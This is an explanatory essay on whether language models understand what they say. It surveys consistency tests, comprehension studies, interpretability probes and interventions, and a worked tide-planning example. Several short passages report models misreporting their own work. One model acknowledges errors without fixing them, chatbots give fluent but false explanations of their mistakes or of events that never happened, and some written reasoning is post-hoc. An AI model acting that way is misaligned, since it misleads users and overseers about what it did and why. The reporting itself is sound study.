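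The newer models still contradicted themselves. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The model may have left a correct option in the question by mistake and then sensibly chosen it, so the low score doesn't necessarily show that it was confused about the concept. When models had to recognise their own valid examples of a concept, they averaged 0.89.

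GPT-4o was the most incoherent model in the 2025 study, but its answers were almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests. These results evidently depend a good deal on which concepts and wordings the researchers choose, so a low score on one test is a poor basis for judging a model overall.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This correlation covers only ten models, and it didn't hold between concepts within a single model. Still, a model with a settled misconception would pass every consistency check, so a user should compare its answers with an outside source as well as with each other.

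Training can also make a model's behaviour more consistent with what it says. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that standard training doesn't generally make a model follow its own stated rules, but that rewarding the model when its behaviour matches them improves consistency.

### Simple sentences

In an earlier study, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 questions that seem too easy to need any special knowledge. Each is about a short statement. For example, if John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, did Mary deceive Lucy? The answer is yes. They asked seven models each question three times with no limit on the length of the answer and three times with a request for a one-word answer. They also gave the questions to 400 people.

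As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 was the best, at 83%, followed by Llama 2 and Falcon at 66%. Google's Bard answered only 66% of the questions the same way all three times, while people almost never changed their answers. In one exchange, Gemini was told that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, but failed to answer whether Franck had been read to. Its reply requested more information, including what John had been reading.

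Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language, perhaps because they had no mechanism for combining grammar and meaning. This was a reasonable judgement of those models, because the questions were short, clear and repeated, and didn't come after a long conversation. But they tested the models between December 2023 and February 2024, and the results didn't last.

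*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) returned to the test and found that a newer OpenAI model, o1, answered every question correctly. It also found that people and models had trouble with the same verbs. For example, if Donna was kissed by Molly, the expected answer to "Was Molly kissed?" is no. But kissing is often mutual, so someone who answers yes may be relying on that fact rather than misreading the grammar.

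The original questions had been public for some time, so o1 could have met them in training, but new ones are easy to write by changing the names and verbs. If o1's score reflects a general ability, the earlier failures showed a weakness of particular models rather than a limit on what language models can do. The improvement may not extend equally to every language. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) tested three leading models on such questions in many languages and reached the conclusion in its title. A test in a new conversation can therefore also change the language, though a failure may reflect the model's weakness in that language more than its grasp of the topic.

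### New mathematics

Anyone who thinks that models understand nothing also has to explain their successes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

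Memorisation is a poor explanation for these results, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. The model also couldn't have produced the proofs by predicting what the user already believed, which is the explanation premise 4 suggests. It may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. Where there is proof code, the checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, so a fluent argument with a gap would fail.

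The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Simple mistakes like this one and the mathematics teacher's dropped minus sign are weak evidence against understanding.

These results are evidence about one model and one subject. They don't show that the voice model in Husk's clip understood spelling, since that model was a different and weaker system. Evidence that AI is uneven should compare two abilities of the same model, but people often compare one model's success with another model's mistake.

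### What uneven ability supports

A single model's performance can also be uneven, as with Llama-3.1-8B's 99.4% and 28.9%. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says people have called this "jagged intelligence: it works when it works". This unevenness has at least three possible interpretations.

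One possibility is that the model understands some subjects and not others. This fits a model that proves theorems but can't complete a rhyme, and we usually describe people this way. It predicts that failures will cluster, so a model that understands medians should pass most of the varied questions about them. Potemkins are harder to explain this way, because the model succeeds and fails on the same concept. The boundaries between what it understands and what it doesn't would have to be finer than school subjects. The philosopher Ben Levinstein suggests in the same article that models have partial hypotheses about how some parts of the world work, alongside shallower rules of thumb. A model might then use a partial hypothesis to answer one question about a concept and a rule of thumb to answer another.

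Another interpretation is that models understand things differently than we do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models often outperform people on language tasks but process and represent language very differently. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats what reasoning models do as a nonhuman kind of reasoning, and points out that understanding often means knowing *how* to do something. If this interpretation is right, a model's mistakes should look strange to us but follow a pattern we could learn. GPT-4o's frequent contradictions of its own examples are hard to reconcile with this, but the low incoherence scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are compatible with it.

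The third possibility is that the model has skill without understanding. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, in Science News, describes a study in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text that AI had generated. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, calls this a paradox, because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* notes that models judge well whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training data. Their scores fall quickly when it doesn't, which suggests pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning.

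New questions can test the claim that a model has "skill without understanding" if the claim means that the model can handle only familiar kinds of question. In that sense, it described many older models well and may still describe current ones on some topics, but it doesn't fit the model that produced the mathematics well. If the claim means instead that no amount of skill would count as understanding, it is Searle's or Bender's claim, and neither the failed rhyme nor the proofs are evidence for or against it.

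The first interpretation is usually the most useful for an ordinary user who got a wrong answer about medians, because it makes the question small enough to test. If the model gives the right median in every new conversation but keeps failing the reversed question, the user has learned that it can find a median but can't reliably construct a list with a given median. It is harder to tell from the answers alone whether the model finds the median by a general method or by several unconnected shortcuts.

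## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

Two models could give the same wrong median for different reasons. One may never have learned the difference between a median and a mean, while the other may have learned it but had something override that knowledge. Their answers may not show the reason for the mistake, so researchers also examine what happens inside the model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and researchers can read and change them while the model runs. Doing so requires access to the model's weights, so most of this research uses freely downloadable models or comes from the companies that build the models.

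### Reading the activity with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some piece of information in a model's internal activity. For example, to test whether a model represents the fact that a city is in France, they run the model on many sentences about cities, record the activity at one layer, and label each record "France" or "elsewhere". The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, then learns a weight for each number in the activity, plus a constant.

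Real activity contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Say the probe learns

score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1

where a positive score means "France". If a new sentence about Marseille produces the activity (1.8, 1.2), the score is 3.6 − 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, so the probe's answer is "France". If a sentence about Rome produces (0.5, 1), the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the answer is "elsewhere". A probe that is right about nearly all new cities is good evidence that the activity contains information about which ones are in France.

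Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about what ink was available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to find their way.

The probe may also have learned to detect something other than the intended concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe for politicians could instead detect politics, or people in general, unless researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) questions how well probes for true and false statements carry over to real use, where the falsehoods may be subtle.

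Probes can even seem to succeed where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without allowing for how many would pass by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 such tests would give about 50 false alarms.

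Meloux and colleagues say that probes and other methods can produce plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. So researchers should check whether the same probe does much worse on an untrained network.

### Changing the activity

An intervention changes the model's internal activity to see whether the output changes in the way the researchers predict. In the example, they could ask the model which language people speak in Rome, and add the direction that the probe associates with France while the model is processing the question:

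(0.5, 1) + (2, −1) = (2.5, 0)

The probe's score rises from −1 to 4. If the answer changes from "Italian" to "French", the model was apparently using this information. If the answer stays "Italian", the probe may have found something that the answer doesn't depend on, or the model may also hold the information somewhere else.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have done this with the model's unspoken choices. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Max (2026) describes one of their experiments in *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. The researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the strongest pattern inside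 the model was the one for "soccer". When they replaced this with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby.

In another experiment, Claude copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The pattern for "nine" appeared inside the model, and the pattern for "seven" appeared a few layers later, but the text it wrote contained no arithmetic. A model can therefore reach a correct result that never appears in its output.

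According to Yetman, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it enables behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A probe tests only the first condition, while interventions help to test the others. Interventions can mislead, though, because a large enough disturbance will change a model's answer whatever the disturbed activity represented. The sport experiment is persuasive because the answer changed specifically to "rugby", rather than to an arbitrary or garbled one.

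### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. This idea is a more detailed version of the inner-organisation account. They divide understanding into three tiers according to what the model connects.

In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture showed it, and its strongest activity occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

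State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's example of tracking changes is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. A single move can flip many of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show which player holds a square. The model still produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening left out of its training.

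Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the model. Linear probes did badly, but more complex probes identified what was on each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. However, the complex probes may have been reconstructing much of the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams also altered the model's internal representation of the board, and the model responded with moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

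In principled understanding, a model finds a rule that unites many separate facts. The evidence comes from the network, mentioned earlier, that first memorised sums in clock arithmetic and then developed a general method. Its numbers wrapped round at 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 13. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the general method operates. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It then scores every possible answer c. For this sum, the score on one circle is

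score = cos(360° × k × (126 − c) / 113)

where k is the circle's speed. The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, on every circle. With only one circle, though, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores from five circles with different speeds. Two are enough to show why this helps:

| Possible answer | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
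| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but their total is clearly highest for 13. Nobody gave the network this method, and it also works for sums that weren't in the training examples.

These results are strong, but they come from small networks that each learned one narrow task. Beckmann and Queloz warn that keeping track of 64 squares doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of the wider world. They also cite research that found comparable mechanisms in large models, including several for ordinary addition.

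### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix of mechanisms", some sophisticated and some crude, that mostly run side by side with little central control. For example, a Claude 3.5 model correctly added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that put the total near 92, another that gave its last two digits as 95, and a third that gave its last digit as 5.

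A crude mechanism can also override a sound one. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit (a group of connected parts that carries out one computation) that handled the logical form correctly. But other mechanisms responded to whether the content was plausible, and these could outweigh the circuit. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid one that all apples are fruits.

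This could explain how a model gets the same question right in one setting and wrong in another. Each mechanism adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. If only "four" and "three" are in contention,

P("four") = e^(score of "four") / [e^(score of "four") + e^(score of "three")]

Suppose a sound counting method gives "four" a score of 3 and a crude shortcut gives "three" a score of 2. The model then answers "four" 73% of the time. Now suppose the transcript contains the answer "three" several times, and a mechanism that copies earlier text adds another 2 to the score of "three". The probability of "four" falls to 27%, although the counting method works as before.

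The numbers are invented, but models do contain copying mechanisms. One of them, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, this makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". This doesn't show that induction heads contribute to context pollution, but a mechanism of this kind would fit the finding that removing a model's earlier replies often restores some of its accuracy.

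A model may also stop using a good mechanism when a simpler one will do. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game. They suspected that simple rules of thumb were enough by then, because few legal moves remained. So a sound mechanism found on one set of questions may not produce the answers to another set. Potemkins could also arise this way, if one mechanism supplied the definition of a concept and a different one applied it.

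### Correct facts behind wrong answers

The studies of letter counting described earlier found information about the right count inside models that gave the wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for the same gap in factual knowledge. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher ÷ all pairs

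The researchers ranked the answers in several ways. Some rankings used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. Another used a linear probe on the model's internal activity. If the probe ranked the answers better than any of the output measures, the researchers counted the difference as hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer was higher for the correct answer in three pairs, its probability of calling the answer true was higher in five, and the probe's score was higher in all eight.

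The full test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The probe beat every output measure for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average it found 40% more knowledge than the best output measure, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

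This is good evidence that even repeated wrong answers can understate what a model has learned. But the probe read the model's activity after the researchers gave the model both the question and a proposed answer. That is more like recognising a name on a list than having the name in mind while saying the wrong one. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 of a model's own answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the correct answer was often not among them.

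The questions were also more obscure than the simple facts that make users doubt a chatbot. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives a more familiar example, in which models might name Seattle as the capital of Washington state but still give a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. This study measured output probabilities, not internal activity. A high probability for Olympia suggests that the model had some relevant knowledge, but it could partly reflect Olympia being a well-known city in the state.

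Gekhman and colleagues asked each question by itself, so their results don't show what happens to a model's knowledge of a fact during a long conversation. Researchers could test this by running the same probe after every turn and checking whether it still ranked the correct answer first when the model began to answer wrongly. If it did, they could strengthen the pattern the probe had detected and see whether the model gave the right answer again.

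### Comparing models with brains

Other research has found that models represent sentences differently from how people do. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, argue that many criticisms of models concern abilities that are separate from language in people. They focus on working out who did what to whom because this ability is closely tied to understanding language.

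In *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned the brains of thirty people as they read 108 sentences. Many of the sentences shared most of their words but differed in meaning. For example, swapping the two people in "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" changes who brought the equipment and who received it.

For each pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a computer model's representations were. They then calculated how well the two sets of similarities agreed. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs with many words in common:

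| Way of representing the sentence | Agreement with activity in the brain's language areas | Agreement with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of how the parts of the sentence relate | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate representation for each role, such as who acted | 0.070 | 0.698 |

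The transformers matched the brain data better than the method that ignored word order, but worse than the two methods that explicitly represented the sentence's structure. They treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

This is evidence that the models' internal organisation isn't very human, but weak evidence that the models don't understand sentences. Even the best method had a correlation of only 0.070 with the brain data. People's own ratings of the sentences had a correlation close to zero with the same data, and those people presumably understood the sentences. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sentences directly, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any method in the table. The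 method that matched the brain data best also used GPT-4 to identify the roles.

The researchers say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent who did what to whom. Someone who thinks understanding requires brain-like processing could still count the study against the models, but Block's Martians, whose minds work very differently from ours, would presumably fail the same test.

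### How far the tools reach

Researchers can't yet look inside a leading chatbot and fully explain why it made a particular mistake. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. That aim has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them to help monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

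Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Its first author, Neel Nanda, also led the studies that found the rotation method and the "mine" and "yours" patterns in Othello-GPT. The change suggests that explaining a large model as thoroughly as a small one is much harder than researchers had hoped, but it doesn't cast doubt on those earlier findings.

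Lindsey also explains why internal evidence is becoming more important. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a user who asks such a model to show its working may see less of how it reached the answer.

### Whether a representation is enough

Even if researchers found the right fact inside a model and showed that the model uses it, a sceptic could still deny that the model understands the fact. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this objection based on climate models. A climate simulation may have no variable that stands for a jet stream, but a suitable classifier could find jet streams in its numbers. We wouldn't say that the simulation understands jet streams, so, according to the objection, we have no reason to say that Othello-GPT understands the board.

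Their first reply is that simple linear probes can read the board, so extracting the information doesn't require a complex classifier. The second is that the patterns for neighbouring squares lie near each other, much as the squares do on a real board. The third is that changing the internal board changes the model's moves to match.

The argument from the layout is the weakest. Li and colleagues found a fainter, more jumbled version of the layout even when they replaced the model's activity with random mathematical transformations of the moves, so some of it may come from the probing method. The argument from interventions is stronger but doesn't fully separate the two cases, because moving the jet stream in a climate simulation would change the simulated weather too.

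A better reply may come from how the patterns arose. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives a model's internal states functions, because it keeps the states that help the model produce the right output. Othello-GPT's patterns arose because tracking the board helped it predict moves. A pattern whose function is to represent a black disc can therefore misrepresent a square, whereas a simulated jet stream isn't there to represent anything to the simulation. On this view, a model can make some mistakes only because it represents something.

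But a representation can have a function without amounting to understanding. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on, yet few people would say the thermostat understands temperature. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations count as knowledge or understanding. Beckmann and Queloz would answer that understanding depends on how representations are connected. The thermostat's strip is connected to little besides a switch, but a version of Othello-GPT trained on expert games took account of distant squares that didn't affect whether its move was legal, much as a strong player considers the whole board.

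Searle would not be persuaded, because he could track an Othello game by moving seeds around a grid according to a rule book, without knowing it was a game. But on the inner-organisation account, a system that keeps an up-to-date record of the board and uses it to choose legal moves understands at least that much about Othello, even if it sometimes gets a square wrong.

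## A worked case: weighing one failure step by step

Following one mistake from start to verdict shows how the checks fit together. The case is fictional, including its counts and probabilities.

A sailor spends an afternoon planning a trip with a chatbot. Early on, the model states that her harbour has two high tides a day, about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. Near the end of the 60-turn conversation, she mentions that high tide was at 6:00 that morning and asks when the next one is. The model answers 6:50 the next morning, but the right answer is about 18:25 the same day. Some coasts have only one high tide a day, and there the model's answer would have been correct.

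She wants to know whether the model understands tides, that is, whether it can reliably work out what follows from the number of high tides in a day. This is the ability account of understanding.

### Running the checks

The sailor checks the app's menu to see which model answered. If the app had switched to a smaller model late in the conversation, she would need to test that model.

In a copy of the conversation, she asks the model to quote its earlier statement about the tides. It quotes the statement correctly but still says the next high tide is tomorrow morning, so lost text isn't the cause of the mistake.

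She then asks the original question 20 times with the full transcript, 20 times with the model's own replies removed, and 20 times in new conversations. She needs developer access to remove the replies, because chat apps generally don't let users delete them. Removing them also removes the statement about two tides, so she adds "This harbour has two high tides a day" to the question in every run.

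The table shows some results she might get, as wrong answers out of 20:

| Full transcript | Replies removed | New conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4 | 1 | The model can do the reasoning, but its earlier replies led it astray |
| 13 | 12 | 1 | Something else in the long conversation caused the mistake, such as her own messages |
| 13 | 14 | 13 | The model can't reliably answer this question in any setting |
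| 1 | 1 | 0 | The original mistake was a rare slip |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | The long conversation contained something the model needed |

Suppose her results match the first row. If removing the replies made no difference, a gap at least as wide as 13 against 4 would appear by chance about one time in 100. A gap at least as wide as 13 against 9 would appear about one time in three, so with that result she would have needed more runs.

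Real experiments have found the same kind of effect. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about videos and gave them the clues one turn at a time. Removing the models' earlier replies raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The sailor's effect is larger, at 45 points, partly because she is testing a question she already knows the model got wrong.

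To check whether the model is following her opinion, she asks again in new conversations and hints at the answer she favours. It makes no mistakes in 20 tries when she leans towards this evening, and four when she leans towards tomorrow morning. It made one with neutral wording. At most, the hints change its answers slightly, and its right answers don't depend on them.

Finally, she asks four questions that apply the idea, five times each and always in a new conversation:

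| Question | Good answer | Right, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High tide is at 6:00 on Monday. How many more come before 6:00 on Wednesday? | Three | 5 |
| When is the low tide after a 6:00 high tide? | Shortly after noon | 5 |
| Another harbour has one high tide a day, at 6:00 today. When is the next? | About 6:50 tomorrow | 5 |
| Can a calendar day in the first harbour have only one high tide? | Yes | 3 |

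The question about the other harbour would expose a model that always adds 12 hours and 25 minutes. The last question is the hardest, because the phrase "two high tides a day" suggests the wrong answer. If high tide is at noon, the previous one was at 23:35 the day before and the next is at 00:25 the day after, so the day with the noon tide has only one.

She had decided beforehand that to pass, the model had to get at least 17 out of 20 right on each of two tests, the original question asked in new conversations and the applied questions. It scored 19 and 18, so it passed.

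### Moving the odds

A standard rule from probability, a form of Bayes' theorem, shows how far each result should change her mind:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if no understanding) / P(evidence if understanding)

The odds here are the odds that the model does not understand tides. Suppose she has no view beforehand, so they start at 1 to 1. She assumes that a model that didn't understand tides would make a mistake like this somewhere in such a conversation with probability 0.7. Long conversations lead capable models astray too, so she gives a model that did understand tides a probability of 0.35. After the mistake, the odds are

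1 × 0.7 / 0.35 = 2

That is 2 to 1 against understanding, or a 67% chance that the model doesn't understand tides. The mistake is real evidence, but it leaves a 33% chance that the model does.

She assumes that a model without understanding would pass the new-conversation tests with probability 0.1, and one with understanding would pass with probability 0.8. Since the model passed, the odds become

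2 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.25

That is 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that it doesn't understand. This is lower than the 50% she started with, because the tests were better evidence than the mistake. If the model had failed, the probabilities would have been 0.9 and 0.2, and the odds

2 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 9

That is 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that it doesn't understand.

The calculation leaves out the runs with the full transcript and the runs with the replies removed. Those runs explain where the mistake came from and support her assumption that a model could understand tides and still make that mistake fairly often.

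### How much the assumed numbers matter

The rule is exact, but the probabilities are her own estimates, and other people would choose different ones. The starting point matters a good deal. This table shows the chance that the model doesn't understand tides, for three people who agree about everything else:

| Before the mistake | After the mistake | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
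| 20% | 33% | 6% | 69% |
| 50% | 67% | 20% | 90% |
| 80% | 89% | 50% | 97% |

The sceptic in the bottom row should be undecided after a pass. Someone as certain as Searle that running a program can never be enough for understanding starts at 100%, and no test result can change that.

How strongly the mistake counts as evidence depends mainly on how often a model that understands tides would make it. If the model had made the mistake in the first reply of a short chat, the sailor might lower that probability from 0.35 to 0.07. After the mistake, the odds would then be 10 to 1 that the model doesn't understand, and a pass would still leave a 56% chance that it doesn't.

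The quality of the tests also matters. If she had asked only textbook questions that a model could answer from memory, a model without understanding might pass with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. A pass would then bring the odds from 2:1 back to 1:1.

### Common errors in judging

Suppose the model had given the wrong tide three times in the long conversation. It is tempting to double the odds each time, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. But the first wrong answer stays in the transcript, so a repeat is likely whether or not the model understands tides. If the probabilities of each repeat are 0.9 without understanding and 0.8 with it, the odds are

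2 × (0.9 / 0.8) × (0.9 / 0.8) = 2.5

That is 2.5 to 1, or 72%, so the two repeats add little to the first mistake.

One error leads to another more strongly in some models than in others. When Suresh and colleagues planted a wrong guess in the earlier replies, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 15.7%, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 48.2% to 46.0%.

Answers can also depend on each other because of how a question is set up. Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. A model that matches one answer to the wrong writer must get at least one more wrong, so Lee compared whole sessions with chance instead of counting each answer separately. Likewise, the sailor's 19 right answers to one question show that the model answers it reliably, but they aren't 19 separate tests of whether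 it understands tides.

Another error is to generalise from one memorable failure. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which people became especially unwilling to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People also tend to expect an AI system that is good or bad at one task to be similarly good or bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that they kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. The model's mistake about the tide is therefore weaker evidence about its advice on knots or sails than the sailor might think. The same habit can also make people too trusting when they take success at one narrow task as a sign of broad competence, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns.

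Many users ask the model to explain its mistake. The sailor's chatbot might reply that it had wrongly assumed a single daily tide. That sounds right, but anyone could work it out from the transcript, and it doesn't explain why the model made the assumption. A chatbot will even explain things that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer asked ChatGPT about an imaginary conversation in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

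In Lee's study, the models learned the writers' true ages and then explained their choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. Yet when the models had no information about where the exam answers came from, DeepSeek was the most confident of the six, at 88%, and the least accurate, at 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The study used only three texts, but it shows that a model can give a fluent diagnosis and still have poor judgement.

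*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested written reasoning more directly. Researchers changed models' internal activity to push them towards wrong answers, then read the reasoning the models wrote. Some of it supported the wrong answer with false premises, and some reached a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers' intervention had caused the errors, so the written reasoning didn't show why the model went wrong.

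However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour on average. But about 7% of leading models' explanations, and 15% of small models', were so misleading that every model using them to make a prediction got it wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether models have special access to their own inner states. They also note that in experiments from the 1970s, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes.

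So it makes sense to treat the model's explanation as a guess and test it. If the model attributes the mistake to the sailor's mention of a trip to a coast with one daily tide, she can delete that message and ask the question again.

Treating understanding as all or nothing is also an error. The calculation has only two possibilities, that the model understands or that it doesn't, but the model got 15 out of 15 on three of the applied questions and 3 out of 5 on the one about calendar days. A good description is that it can work out tide times, is less reliable when a familiar phrase suggests the wrong answer, and can lose track of the number of tides in a long conversation. This is more useful to the sailor than the 20%, because the sailor can use it to judge when to be careful.

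### Restarting or arguing on

The sailor still has a trip to plan, and she can either keep correcting the model or start a new conversation. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared several ways to recover after a user has repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The study tested seven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which makes 14 combinations:

| Attempted repair | Combinations restored to normal |
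|---|---|
| Asking the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| Taking the claim back | 2 of 14 |
| Asking the model to check itself | 3 of 14 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Starting afresh | 14 of 14 |

A fresh start was almost certain to succeed, because "normal" meant the model's behaviour without the earlier pressure. The standard was also strict, so the low scores for the other repairs don't mean they had no effect. On the harder questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 97% under pressure and 34% after the request to ignore the pressure, compared with 8% in a clean conversation.

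Supplying evidence worked much better than asking the model to ignore the claim. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added trusted evidence, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% after the request alone. The evidence came from the test's own answers, so this is a best case, but the result suggests that pasting in a tide table would help more than telling the model to think again.

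A model can apologize for an error without correcting it. In *SecondChance* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b told the user about an error in 61% of its runs on one set of tasks but corrected none of those errors. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler version. A user asks for help with a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is about why a product launch failed, the assistant adds the causes, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

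Lin and colleagues also gave two Gemini 2.5 models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. The same model graded the responses, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Evidence from programming supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model that had failed a coding exercise four times got four more tries with reasoning turned on. It solved 38 of 47 such exercises in a fresh conversation, compared with 47 of 74 when it kept the old one. The paper calls the benefit of starting fresh likely but modest. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding tool, recommends correcting Claude early. After two failed corrections, it recommends clearing the conversation and writing a better first message. The guide gives no figures for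 this advice.

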